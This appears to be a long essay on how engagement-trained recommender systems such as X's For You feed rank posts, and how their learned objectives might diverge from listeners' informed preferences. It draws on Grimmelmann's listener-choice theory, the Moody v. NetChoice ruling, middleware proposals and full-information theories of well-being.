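# Recommender systems that diverge from their listeners' interests, and how to audit them

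## How a recommender learns what to show

A recommender system is software that picks the few items each person sees from a supply too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders order the posts on Facebook and X, the videos on TikTok and YouTube, the songs on Spotify and the stories on Apple News. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the usual reason for having them: publishing has become so easy that speech is no longer scarce, but listeners' attention still is.

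A *listener* is anyone who receives speech or other content, and a *speaker* is a person or organisation whose content is on offer. *Selection* is choosing which of that content to show to listeners. Newspaper editors have always done this for all their readers at once, whereas a recommender does it separately for each listener, many times a day. It learns what to show mostly from *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) call this engagement-based ranking and state its premise, that if someone engages with an item, they wanted to see it. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference.

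X is the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommender's code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that all 30 ranking weights in the September 2025 release had a default value of zero, so readers could see which reactions the system predicted but not which it rewarded. X published a rewritten version in January 2026 and added the working weights on 13 August, as Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian trade press in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X still withholds the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

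*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough, gives the fullest account of the August code. Its writer used AI to help read the repository. The walkthrough's figures match those in other accounts where they overlap. Bekavac and Mayer caution that, with any such release, outsiders cannot confirm that the company runs the code it publishes.

### From thousands of posts to thirty-five

Brown divides a typical recommender into four stages, following a description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation narrows the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the listener. Ranking scores each of these, and re-ranking adjusts the order, for instance so that one speaker does not fill the screen. X's system has a similar structure, with larger numbers and another round of visibility checks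 after ranking.

When a listener opens For You, X's default feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts from several sources at once. One source, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the listener follows. Another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. It represents the listener and each post as lists of numbers, learned from past behaviour, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best fit the listener's. The system never scores a post that no source retrieves, so no later setting can bring it back.

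The ranking model then predicts how the listener will respond to each candidate post. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X (2026) describes it as a port of its open Grok-1 model. In the January version, its inputs included the last 128 posts the listener had engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. For each candidate, it outputs about sixty numbers. Most are probabilities that the listener will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, copying its link, reporting it, or following or muting its author. A few are quantities, such as the number of seconds the listener will spend looking at the post. The list has grown quickly. Twitter's April 2023 ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, by Milli and colleagues' count, and Bekavac and Mayer found fifteen in the 2025 code.

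The next step uses those sixty numbers to calculate the closest thing X's system has to a measure of a post's relevance. The model itself has no output for relevance.

### The weighted sum

Write $p_k(u,i)$ for the estimated probability that listener $u$ reacts to item $i$ in way $k$, and $w_k$ for the weight that the operator gives to reactions of that kind. The score is then

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(u,i)$$

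and, before any adjustments, the feed runs from the highest score down.

An example with invented probabilities and weights shows how the choice of $w_k$ can change the ranking. Suppose the model gives post 1 a probability of 0.10 for a like and 0.02 for a reply, and gives post 2 0.04 for a like and 0.08 for a reply. If a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10, post 1 scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and post 2 scores 0.04 + 0.80 = 0.84, so post 2 ranks first. If the operator lowers the reply weight to 0.5, the scores become 0.11 and 0.08, and the order reverses even though the listener, the posts and the predictions are the same. The two posts tie only when a reply weighs the same as a like, so an operator who values replies even slightly more than likes will put post 2 first.

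X values them much more. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists the main positive weights in the August configuration, and the last two rows below come from the walkthrough.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
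| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, the same ratio as in the first pair of invented weights, so X's values would also rank post 2 first, at 0.42 against 0.15. For original posts between people who follow each other, X adds a bonus of 15 to the reply weight, which raises the ratio to 40. The bonus adds little to the score of a friend's post if the model predicts that the listener is unlikely to reply.

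Each weight multiplies an estimate of how likely one particular listener is to do something, not a count of likes or reports. A claim that spread after X published the weights, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore mistaken. People report posts far less often than they like them, so the report term needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect. On the bare coefficients, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report takes 0.234 off the score, enough to push post 1 below zero. The size of a weight is still a poor guide to its influence on the feed, because a term changes the order of posts only to the extent that its prediction differs from post to post, which the table doesn't show.

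Weighted sums of this kind usually include more than engagement. In an illustrative formula that Brown takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, likes, comments, shares and viewing time raise a post's score, while the estimated probabilities that it comes from a fake account, carries low-quality news or is clickbait lower it. These last three classify the item rather than predict what the listener will do. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray conclude that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement".

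### Adjustments after the sum

X then adjusts the scores using hand-written rules. If the negative predictions for a post outweigh the positive ones, the system compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every ordinary post. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and later ones approach a floor of 25%. The system multiplies by 0.75 the scores of posts from accounts the listener doesn't follow, and of replies and reposts from accounts they do follow. Finally, it spreads out posts that are too similar.

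The fifty remaining posts then go through visibility checks, which are stricter for strangers' posts than for those from followed accounts because wrongly hiding something a listener asked for is considered the worse mistake. About thirty-five posts reach the screen. The software that places advertisements may still move ordinary posts so that each advertisement sits beside suitable content.

### Logging and retraining

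The listener scrolls, and the platform records what he or she does with each post. That record changes later feeds at two speeds.

A recommender can adapt quickly to a listener through the model's inputs. When the listener likes a post, that like becomes part of the recent history used for the model's next predictions, which on X can be a few minutes later. The system may reuse a set of scored posts for up to three minutes, so an immediate refresh often brings up familiar material. The new like updates the information about the listener without changing the model itself.

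Retraining is slower and changes the model. Engineers take many logged cases, each recording a listener, a post and the reactions that followed, and adjust the model's parameters until its probabilities fit what happened. The usual penalty for a single prediction is $-\log p$ if the reaction occurred and $-\log(1-p)$ if it did not, so a confident wrong prediction is penalized far more than a hesitant one. Doing well on this measure means only that the model's probabilities match how often reactions occur, so that those given a probability of 0.08 happen about eight times in a hundred.

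But the log holds reactions only to posts that the system chose to show. If the model wrongly predicts that nobody will care about a new author, few people see the author's posts, and little evidence arrives to correct the mistake. X addresses this with a modest amount of deliberate exploration, in which the system can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The data on other authors still comes from earlier selections, and the listeners who produced it may have changed in response to what they saw.

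### Purpose, target, weights and learned objective

People who argue about what a feed is "for" often mean different things. One is the operator's *stated purpose*. Brown quotes a typical statement that recommenders help people find "items of interest" when there is too much to look through.

The *training target* is narrower than the purpose. It is the quantity the model is trained to predict, which here is the reactions in the log. A model can predict these reactions perfectly and still fail to serve the purpose. For example, if it correctly predicts that a listener will reply angrily to a post and regret it, the prediction is a success by the standard of its training.

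The *ranking weights* are also separate. The operator sets them and can change them overnight without retraining anything, as the example of the two posts showed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that platforms change them often, and that Twitter had already revised its published formula once in the short time since releasing it in 2023. So a table of weights describes a system only as it was on a given date.

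The *learned objective* is what the trained recommender in fact promotes, which may differ from what its operator says it is for. It results from all the parts described above working together, from the sources of candidates to the last adjustment. It isn't written in any file and becomes visible only in what listeners are shown. For example, if angry posts draw more replies than calm ones, and a ranker gives replies a high weight, it will promote angry posts much as if someone had written in a bonus for them, even though nothing in its code refers to anger. Its engineers may not know this is happening and may sincerely deny it.

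*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an expert comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that preferences that could once be written into the source code of X's recommender are now in its trained model. According to the comment, the model learned them from likes, replies and reposts, and therefore favours populist and right-wing speakers who are good at provoking those reactions. This mechanism is plausible, but finding out whether X's feed has that slant requires examining its output, because the code can't confirm it or rule it out. Bekavac and Mayer ran into the same limit on a smaller question. They could see that the ranking model uses an author's verification status, but not whether it raises or lowers a post's score.

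The August weights do not remove this difficulty, because someone can know that a like counts for 0.5 without knowing which posts the model predicts a given listener will like. Access to a working model helps more, and ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) relays X's statement that outside researchers trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system before the release. But a copy that others trained may not have learned what X's model learned from X's logs. Someone who wants to know the learned objective of a live feed has to compare what it shows real people with a baseline.

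The most important comparison for listeners is between what a recommender trained on engagement shows them and what they would choose if they knew what each available item contained and how it would affect them. Do the two differ, and if so, by how much, and how could anyone measure the gap?

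## Listener-directed and speaker-directed matching

A feed can follow the choices of its readers, of the people who want to be read, or of the company that runs it, and most feeds mix the three. In *Listeners' Choices* (2019), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann provides a way to distinguish them. He treats speech as a *matching problem* in which billions of people speak, billions listen, and something has to determine who hears whom.

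If each of $n$ listeners hears one of $m$ speakers, there are $m^n$ possible matchings. Three speakers and two listeners have nine possible matchings, and a billion of each have $10^{9{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. One of the possible matchings is always in effect, because some people listen to others even when nobody arranges it.

The matching procedure affects who benefits. Grimmelmann illustrates this with David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 result about marriage. Each man proposes to the woman he likes best, each woman keeps her best offer so far, and the rejected men propose to the next woman on their lists. The process always ends in a stable matching, in which no man and woman would both prefer each other to the partners they have. Of all the stable matchings, it produces the one that best suits whichever side proposes.

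The same thing can happen with speech. Suppose speaker 1 prefers to address Ann and speaker 2 prefers to address Ben, but Ann prefers to hear speaker 2 and Ben prefers to hear speaker 1. If the speakers propose, both speakers get their first choice and both listeners get their second. If the listeners propose, with the same preferences, both listeners get their first choice and both speakers get their second.

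The example assumes that a speaker can take only one listener, as in marriage, but most speech can reach many. If Ann and Ben both want speaker 2, they can play the same recording. Listeners therefore seldom compete with one another, but speakers who want the same ten minutes of Ann's evening must compete, because attention can't be copied. Much of Grimmelmann's theory follows from this difference between listeners and speakers.

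An arrangement is *listener-directed* when listeners' choices decide which speakers they hear, and *speaker-directed* when speakers' choices or payments decide which listeners they reach. This contrast runs through Grimmelmann's work, though he does not use the two labels as technical terms. He uses both adjectives in passing, calling search engines highly listener-directed and advertising engines highly speaker-directed, and he places Facebook's News Feed somewhere in between.

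### Three scarcities and four functions

*Bandwidth* is the capacity of a medium to carry speech. Twentieth-century television had few channels, so somebody had to select a few speakers before viewers could choose among them. The internet has removed most of that limit, and listeners' *attention* is now scarce. Nobody can follow a book and the radio news at once, and other people can take a listener's attention without permission, as when a subway preacher distracts someone who is trying to read.

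Listeners also lack knowledge of what they are choosing, a scarcity Grimmelmann calls *ignorance*. Unlike speakers, they must choose before they know what will be said, and by the time they find out they have already given it their attention, which is why clickbait works. In a later article, *Listeners’ Choices Online* (2025), Grimmelmann adds that ignorance leads people to choices they would not have made had they known what the speech would be. This is very close to the gap between what listeners pick and what they would prefer if informed. He nevertheless builds the theory on listeners’ choices rather than their interests.

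The 2025 article also divides the work of intermediaries into four functions.

| Function | How speaker and listener come together | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | One speaker reaches a large audience, which receives the speech automatically | Radio, television |
| Delivery | The speaker picks the listener | Post, telephone, email |
| Hosting | The listener picks the speaker | A website, a video library, an app store |
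| Selection | An intermediary advises the listener on what to pick | Search engines, recommended feeds |

One company can perform several of these functions. YouTube hosts a video by making it available on request and selects it by recommending it to someone, and it can host a video without ever recommending it. The functions also affect listeners' attention differently. An extra song on Spotify doesn't affect a person who never plays it, but a run of telemarketing calls keeps a friend from getting through. In a feed, moving one post up moves another down. Grimmelmann concludes that a law can sensibly require a host to carry all lawful speakers, but not require a feed to treat them alike, since there is no neutral ranking for the law to enforce.

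### Why listeners should break the tie

Grimmelmann's five-step argument for putting listeners' choices first is meant to work under any theory of what justifies free speech.

1. Free speech protects communication, which takes a willing speaker and a willing listener. If the police arrest a woman who is criticising the mayor, drown her out with air horns, or arrest her audience instead, they break the same connection at different points.
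2. A listener can attend to only one or a few speakers at a time, while perhaps a billion others are available. Hearing one means shutting out nearly all the rest.
3. Speakers' wishes therefore conflict. Suppose one person is attacking the mayor in a lecture hall and another is praising him next door, and a listener wants to hear the praise. Both speakers want her, and one has to go without.
4. The two speakers' claims aren't equal. Forcing the listener to stay with the critic breaks up a willing pair, while letting her leave disappoints the critic but breaks up no willing pair.
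5. Without her choice, anyone settling the conflict would have to compare the speakers themselves or the worth of what they say. Most theories of free speech require neutrality on both. The listener may be as partisan as she likes, and a law that defers to her can still be neutral.

Listeners can also conflict with each other. A street protest reaches some passers-by who want to hear it and others who don't. Silencing it would cut the protesters off from the people who want to listen, so the willing listeners take priority. A telephone call reaches one person, who can refuse it without stopping anyone else from listening. For calls, Grimmelmann claims only that siding with the listener is plausible and fits the rest of the theory.

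Often the better solution is to separate willing listeners from unwilling ones. He calls the effort this takes *separation costs*, and finds that American courts tend to place them on whoever can do the separating with the least effort. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop further mail from a particular sender. Each house has its own address, so the sender could remove one from its list and still reach the others. But passers-by who dislike what is on a drive-in cinema's screen have to look away, because shielding the screen would cost far more.

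This is a strong argument against a government that wants to choose the speakers itself. Its implications for a company that does the choosing are less clear, and Grimmelmann uses it mainly to work out which laws would help listeners and which would hinder them. The argument also assumes that everyone can tell what the listener chose. A woman's preference is obvious when the police drag her from one lecture hall to another, but it isn't obvious from a log of what she clicked last week.

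### Where the distinction becomes difficult

Substack, a newsletter service, hosts posts for people who read them on its website and delivers them to people who get them by email. It also lets authors import mailing lists, so some recipients may never have asked for the newsletter. Grimmelmann counts Substack as a delivery intermediary for anyone who objects to the newsletter as spam. But delivery is listener-directed when the recipient chose to subscribe, and speaker-directed when only the author chose to send the email, as with a stranger on an imported list.

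Push notifications divide in a similar way. Like telephone calls, they arrive at a moment someone else picks. If a listener has asked for an alert whenever a certain journalist posts, the listener's choice still governs. If the app sends alerts about whatever is most likely to bring people back, the company is choosing, rather than the listener or the author of the post, so neither "listener-directed" nor "speaker-directed" really fits.

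Autoplay does not fit neatly into Grimmelmann's definition of selection, in which an intermediary tells people about content that they can then choose to consume. The viewer chooses the first video, but the next one starts unless the viewer stops it. Stopping it takes one tap, so the separation cost is low, but the viewer has to decide while knowing little about what is coming. A platform that logs the resulting minutes as watch time will record a failure to act as interest.

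A promoted post that the listener enjoys is still speaker-directed, because the advertiser's payment put it in the feed. The label describes how a match came about, regardless of how it turned out. A listener-directed match can also turn out badly. Grimmelmann mentions a film that he chose to see on its opening weekend and regretted. Counting the promoted posts in a feed therefore doesn't measure its divergence from informed preference, since an informed listener might have picked some of them and rejected some of the unpaid posts.

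The most common case, a feed inferred from past behaviour, is also the hardest. On X, the feed is inferred from the listener's likes and replies, but the company sets the weights, and speakers who know the weights can write for them. Someone who likes a post is making a choice about that post, and may have no view about what tomorrow's feed should contain. Grimmelmann describes using a ranked feed as delegating the choice to the platform. This fairly describes someone who has tried both a ranked and a chronological feed and prefers the ranked one, but not someone who opened the app and took what came up. A feed can respond closely to a listener without being under the listener's direction. How far such a feed is listener-directed depends on whether listeners know how their behaviour will affect it and can change that effect.

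### The loyalty test

Grimmelmann judges a selection intermediary by its loyalty to the people who use it, a test he developed for search engines. What someone wants from a search is subjective, and the engine can only estimate it. But whether the engine shows the results that best fit its own estimate is a matter of fact, and it is disloyal if it shows others instead.

In symbols, let $\hat r(u,i)$ be the system's best estimate of how relevant listener $u$ would find item $i$. The system is disloyal if it ranks item $j$ above item $i$ even though

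$$\hat r(u,i) > \hat r(u,j).$$

Suppose a search engine estimates the relevance of an independent shoe review at 0.8 and that of a shop run by the search engine's owner at 0.6. It fails the test if it ranks the shop first. If its honest estimate for the shop were 0.9, it would pass with the same ranking, even if every shopper would have preferred the review, because the test doesn't use the true relevance $r(u,i)$.

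That omission is deliberate, because it lets a regulator act against deception without deciding which results are correct. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), his summary of the search-engine article, Grimmelmann writes that preventing dishonesty is a proper basis for regulation but disagreement over the right results is not. In his slightly broader 2025 version, regulators may stop a search engine from lying to its users and "might be able to" prevent some of the conflicts of interest that tempt it to give users less than its best.

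If a recommender's only estimate of what a listener wants is the weighted sum of predicted reactions, then $\hat r(u,i)$ is the score itself. Since the system also ranks by that score, it can't fail the test. For example, it may put a post at the top because it predicts an angry reply. Even if the listener comes to regret that reply, the ranking still follows the system's own estimates, so the system passes despite serving her badly.

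One could resist this conclusion by denying that predicted engagement is an estimate of relevance, but then there is nothing to compare the feed with, and the test gives no result. One could also apply the test to everything the company knows, rather than only to its ranking software. If its staff have learned from surveys that listeners regret their angry exchanges, and the ranker promotes those exchanges anyway, the company is departing from its own best judgement and fails the test. This version is closer to what people ordinarily mean by loyalty, but it makes a company that never asks its listeners anything less likely to fail than one that asks and does nothing, because the first has no better judgement to depart from.

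Grimmelmann seems to accept engagement as good evidence. He notes that Facebook and other platforms have extensive evidence that people stay longer and engage with more posts when the feed isn't chronological, and he calls this "a legitimate user preference". In his 2019 article, he is more careful and warns that observers sometimes mistake what people do for what they sincerely want to say or hear. That earlier caution seems right. People may stay longer because they enjoy the feed or because they find it hard to stop, and the length of their stay doesn't show which.

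The test has a smaller difficulty even when a system really does estimate relevance, because someone must decide which parts of the system belong to that estimate and which depart from it. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, plausibly for the listener's sake. It may also move posts so that each advertisement sits beside suitable content, which serves the advertiser. Both change the order produced by the weighted sum, but only the second looks disloyal to the listener. Telling them apart requires knowing why each rule exists.

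### Whose speech is a feed?

American courts have approached feeds mainly from the platform's side. Texas barred large social-media platforms from restricting content for its political viewpoint, and Florida barred them from restricting content from political candidates or journalistic enterprises. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged both laws, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024. The holding concerned only the standard for challenging a law as a whole. But a majority of five justices also said, though the decision did not require it, that a platform's "selection, ordering, and labeling of third-party posts" is protected expression under the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution. In a passage quoted in Alan Chen's *Pluralism and Listeners’ Choices Online* (2025), the majority likened platforms to editors, cable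 operators and parade organisers. On this reasoning, the platform is a speaker, and the state may not make it include messages it would rather leave out.

Grimmelmann thinks this gets the interests in the wrong order. The person reading a Facebook feed has an opinion on whether a cousin's photographs of apple pie are worthier than a friend's story about a queue at the grocery store, but Facebook has no real opinion on the matter. If a state forces political posts into that feed, it wrongs the reader through what Grimmelmann calls compelled listening. He also thinks this is a better answer to Texas. Facebook would be uncomfortable claiming that it wants to discriminate by viewpoint, but a reader who subscribes to one political magazine and not its rival does so openly and is exercising free speech.

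The choice between these two lines of reasoning matters more when a company ranks posts against its listeners' wishes than it does for the laws in *Moody*, since both count against forcing posts into a feed. If the feed is valuable as the company's own expression, the company is still entitled to rank posts in ways listeners dislike. Grimmelmann argues that the feed's value derives from the listeners, which would make the company's claim weakest when it acts against their interests. He also thinks that a law could require platforms to host posts without regard to viewpoint while leaving selection to them, a possibility the majority didn't consider separately.

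However, his reading is a proposal, not the law. *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy*, another article in the *Southern California Law Review*, says courts have largely ignored whether the First Amendment protects anyone from compelled listening. Grimmelmann himself accepts that, outside some narrow situations, people have no First Amendment right not to be spoken to.

### Adding feeds without taking any away

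Under Grimmelmann's theory, a law may require platforms to offer a chronological feed but should not make it the only feed. Requiring the option is practical because a chronological feed has a clear definition, which is every post from the accounts a person follows, newest first. "Everything that would interest this person" has no such definition, and a chronological feed of everything posted to X would be too much for anyone to read. Listeners who have both feeds can choose between them, whereas allowing only the chronological feed would take the ranked feed away from people who want it. Grimmelmann himself used only the chronological order on Twitter, and he defends the ranked feed on other people's behalf.

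Under the reasoning in *Moody*, even requiring the option looks suspect, since the state would be telling a speaker to offer an arrangement it didn't choose. From the listener's side, the requirement takes nothing from anyone. But the option does little for listeners if it is hard to find or if the app returns to the ranked feed each time it opens. Grimmelmann's account of separation costs implies that how easily a listener can switch should matter as much as whether the option exists.

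A platform that offers a chronological feed still gives listeners only one ranked feed, its own. Researchers at Stanford have proposed *middleware*, meaning third-party software built into a large platform that "would curate and order the content that users see". The platform would still host the posts, but listeners would choose which of several competing firms selected posts for them. Web search already works this way, since one company hosts a page and people can find it through Google, Bing or DuckDuckGo. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the technology analyst Ben Thompson made a related proposal to split it into two companies. One would hold the posts and the network of followers, and the other would run the apps and sell advertising. Rival app makers could pay the first company for the same access. Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads do something similar with servers that copy posts from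 one another. Each server can have its own moderation policy, and users can move to another server without losing their contacts.

Grimmelmann likes middleware because it makes selectors compete on how well they select. A platform that combines hosting with selection can keep its listeners even when its feed disappoints them, because the people they want to hear are on the platform, whereas a firm that only selects would have to do it well. He distinguishes middleware from software such as an advertisement blocker, which selects from what the platform has already selected. The difference matters for a system like X's, where a post that no source retrieves never gets a score. Software that starts from the finished feed can remove or reorder posts, but it can't restore those the platform left out.

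This kind of competition helps only listeners who can tell a good selector from a bad one. The ignorance that makes it hard for listeners to choose posts also makes it hard to choose a firm to select posts for them. A middleware company funded by advertising would have the same reason as a platform to train on clicks, and its listeners might stay with it for the same reasons they stay with platforms now. Middleware would let people leave a feed they know they dislike, but it would do less for people who haven't noticed that their feed has diverged from their informed preference.

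### Chen's reply

Chen accepts much of this but worries about how lawmakers could use it. He imagines a company called Balanced Social Media, which selects posts that someone else hosts. It mostly follows its users' choices, but it also flags posts that may be false and links to a source that disputes them. It occasionally shows people who read only one political side a post from the other, perhaps after ten consecutive stories from their own side. It also inserts its own messages about using social media responsibly. The terms of service disclose all of this, and users can't turn any of it off. Chen thinks that Grimmelmann's principles might allow a legislature to ban the service, or that the threat of regulation might deter anyone from offering it.

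The flags are the least convincing part of the example because they leave the selection alone and tell listeners something about a post before they give it their attention. On Grimmelmann's account, they therefore reduce ignorance. The company's own messages raise the separate issue of whether a selector must treat its own content like everyone else's. The opposing posts do conflict with the loyalty test, since the company shows them to people because it expects those people not to want them.

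Chen anticipates the objection that a company this open about its methods isn't disloyal. He replies that choosing a platform is different from choosing what to hear on it, and cites a Deloitte survey in which 91% of people said they agreed to terms of service without reading them. Both points have merit, but they apply to different people. Someone who joins Balanced Social Media to have his views challenged has chosen the opposing posts, as a newspaper subscriber chooses columnists he disagrees with, while someone who never read the terms has not. A switch would easily separate the two, and Grimmelmann mentions such a switch as a minimum when a platform favours its own content. So the example is difficult mainly because Chen has specified that there is no switch. The remaining disagreement is whether a law may require one, and under *Moody* the company could answer that its refusal is part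 of its speech.

Chen also asks whether regulation is needed when niche social networks already give dissatisfied listeners an alternative. These networks help someone who wants to talk about films in peace, but they don't improve the feed of someone who stays on a large platform because friends and colleagues are there. Middleware addresses that problem.

Chen's objection about persuasion is harder to answer. Speakers often most want to reach people who disagree with them, and he writes that if listeners can limit themselves to what they already want to hear, their choices can work as "a kind of quiet heckler's veto". Grimmelmann partly answers this in his discussion of doorbells. American law generally lets a canvasser knock and lets the householder refuse from then on, so the speaker gets one chance with people who haven't made up their minds. Feeds seldom give speakers a similar first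 chance. X's boost for little-known authors comes closest, but it depends on how few followers and views they have, not on whether they disagree with the listener.

Listeners' lack of control over a feed trained on engagement doesn't by itself make the feed a forum for persuasion either. Whether more control would narrow what listeners hear is an empirical question, and neither Chen nor Grimmelmann offers measurements. They disagree less on the principle than their exchange might suggest. Grimmelmann calls the fear of echo chambers a powerful argument for anyone who thinks free speech exists to serve self-government, and concedes that it would beg the question to reply that listeners should have what they choose. Miller's *Unchosen Listening* (2025) goes further and defends unchosen listening in its own right.

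## What a listener would choose with full information

Everyone in that dispute appeals to what listeners want, but the phrase can mean what a listener does, what she says she wants, or what she would want if she knew more. What is good for her may differ from all three.

Suppose Joan opens an app at half past ten on a weeknight and watches clips of politicians shouting at each other. If asked, she would sincerely say she wanted long explanations of the news. The app also has a two-hour concert by a band she has never heard of. If she knew what everything on the app contained and how it would affect her, she would play the concert to the end, even knowing how tired she would be at work the next day. The best thing for her might be to close the app and go to sleep.

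Joan's behaviour favours the clips, but she says she prefers the explanations. With full information she would choose the concert, and sleep might be best for her. A recommender trained on engagement has evidence only about the clips, and even that evidence can mislead. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* describes an experiment in which 750 people used a custom music player and adapted their engagement to how they thought the recommender worked. For example, a listener may skip a song she likes so that the service doesn't fill her queue with similar ones.

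The concert and sleep are harder to tell apart in principle than the clips and the explanations. According to one family of philosophical theories, Joan's good is just what she would choose if she knew everything relevant.

### Full-information accounts of a person's good

The simplest desire-based theory holds that something is good for a person if she wants it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) adds a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, although the marriage would be doomed. People can also fail to want what would benefit them, like Joan with the concert, or someone who would love pineapple but has never tried it.

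In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant information to mind at an appropriate time, without anyone telling her what to value. Joan might recall, each time she reaches for the app, how she felt after the last ten clips. If her desire for more clips fades, it was irrational in Brandt's sense, and if it survives, it is rational, however trivial the clips are. Brandt required only the facts available at the time, while later versions of the theory require more.

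Peter Railton added a second point of view, that of the same person with full information. In Railton (1986), *Moral Realism*, a dehydrated tourist named Lonnie can drink milk or water. Water would make him feel better and milk would make him feel worse, whatever he believes or wants. A fully informed Lonnie would see this and want the actual Lonnie to want water. In another paper, quoted by Shemmer, Railton says a person's good is what "he would want himself to want" if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning.

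The double "want" is there because information can change a person's tastes. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has tasted many good wines and wants a fancy one for himself, but knows that his ordinary self wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. Similarly, a version of Joan who had heard every recording ever made might spend her evening on difficult jazz. Railton's theory is about what that version would want for Joan as she is, tired and with her current taste in music.

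On Shemmer's reading, James Griffin holds in *Well-Being* (1986) that it is only reasonable to desire what is already valuable or good. Joan's informed desire could therefore be evidence that the concert is good for her, but it couldn't make the concert good. David Enoch's watch analogy, which Gwern quotes in *Against utilitarianism*, raises a similar objection to Brandt and Railton. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and nobody would have a reason to check. So if wanting something makes it good, why insist that the wanting be well informed? Railton's answer, as Shemmer reports it, is that informed desires are the ones people should want to have.

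The theory may also be circular. An informed self could be spiteful, or could want a life of leisure for herself and hard work for her ordinary counterpart. The theory seems to need her to be benevolent, but being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory set out to define. Zhuang (2025) argues more generally that Railton's account either is circular or has trouble giving people a reason to care about what their informed selves would want.

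Someone who wants to measure a feed doesn't have to settle whether the concert is good because informed Joan would choose it, or she would choose it because it is good. Her informed choice is worth finding out either way. But the theories can disagree when Joan is tired. If informed Joan would want tired Joan to want the concert, then on Railton's view the concert is good for her, and a friend who tells her to go to bed is mistaken. On Griffin's view, the friend could be right. Divergence compares the feed with Joan's informed preference, so a feed that offered her the concert would score perfectly even if the friend is right.

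### Could one person compare everything?

The most famous objection is that nobody could be fully informed in the required sense. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, writes that people often think they could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once, but she doubts that the idea is coherent. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. Some facts about a life are available only to someone living it. To compare a nun's life with a gambler's, an informed person would have to know what it is like to live each one, but a person who sees the world as the nun does cannot also see it as the gambler does.

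In reconstructing Sobel's argument, Gwern considers two ways around this. The judge might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but a gambler who remembers thirty years in a convent isn't having an ordinary gambler's experience. Alternatively, the judge might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Each experience is then authentic, but the judge has separate verdicts from the nun and the gambler, and no obvious rule for combining them.

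Several replies to Sobel lower the standard. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life without taking up its point of view. Gwern objects that Sobel requires a judge who never errs, which no ethical theory can supply. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, points out that a theory requiring less than full information might avoid the objection altogether. Tupa's reply helps least with music, since a description of a song is a poor substitute for hearing it. The appeals to rough rankings and to less than full information are more persuasive, and they suit feeds particularly well.

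Comparing two songs is easier than comparing two lives, because Joan can hear both songs in ten minutes and remain the same person, and a slight mistake about which she prefers matters little. A researcher also doesn't need a complete ranking of her options if the only question is whether she would choose the concert over the clips. The problem of remembering earlier lives does return on a small scale, because a ninth song sounds different after eight like it, and a fourth report of the same event adds little. But the researcher can vary the order or leave a week between hearings to reduce this effect.

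The remaining problem is mostly the number of posts. X gathers a few thousand candidates each time someone opens the feed, and sampling three thousand of them for ten seconds each would take more than eight hours. Joan could have an informed preference between any two posts but still be unable to form one over all of them.

### When hearing it changes the judgement

Murphy quotes another of Sobel's points, which still applies when the choice is among posts rather than lives. People can value things as they do largely because of the limits that these theories remove. Ignorance, which Grimmelmann counts as a scarcity, is part of what makes a thriller or a joke enjoyable. A listener who knows everything that happens in a thriller can't be in suspense, so defining informed preference as what she would pick with that knowledge would undervalue nearly every thriller.

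Railton's second point of view solves this case, because a Joan who has already heard the story can want the Joan who hasn't to hear it unspoiled. In practice, the best evidence of such a preference is whether people who have just finished the thriller are glad they heard it. This evidence is less reliable for tastes that take time to develop, since someone's verdict on her first opera may be a poor guide to what she would think after ten.

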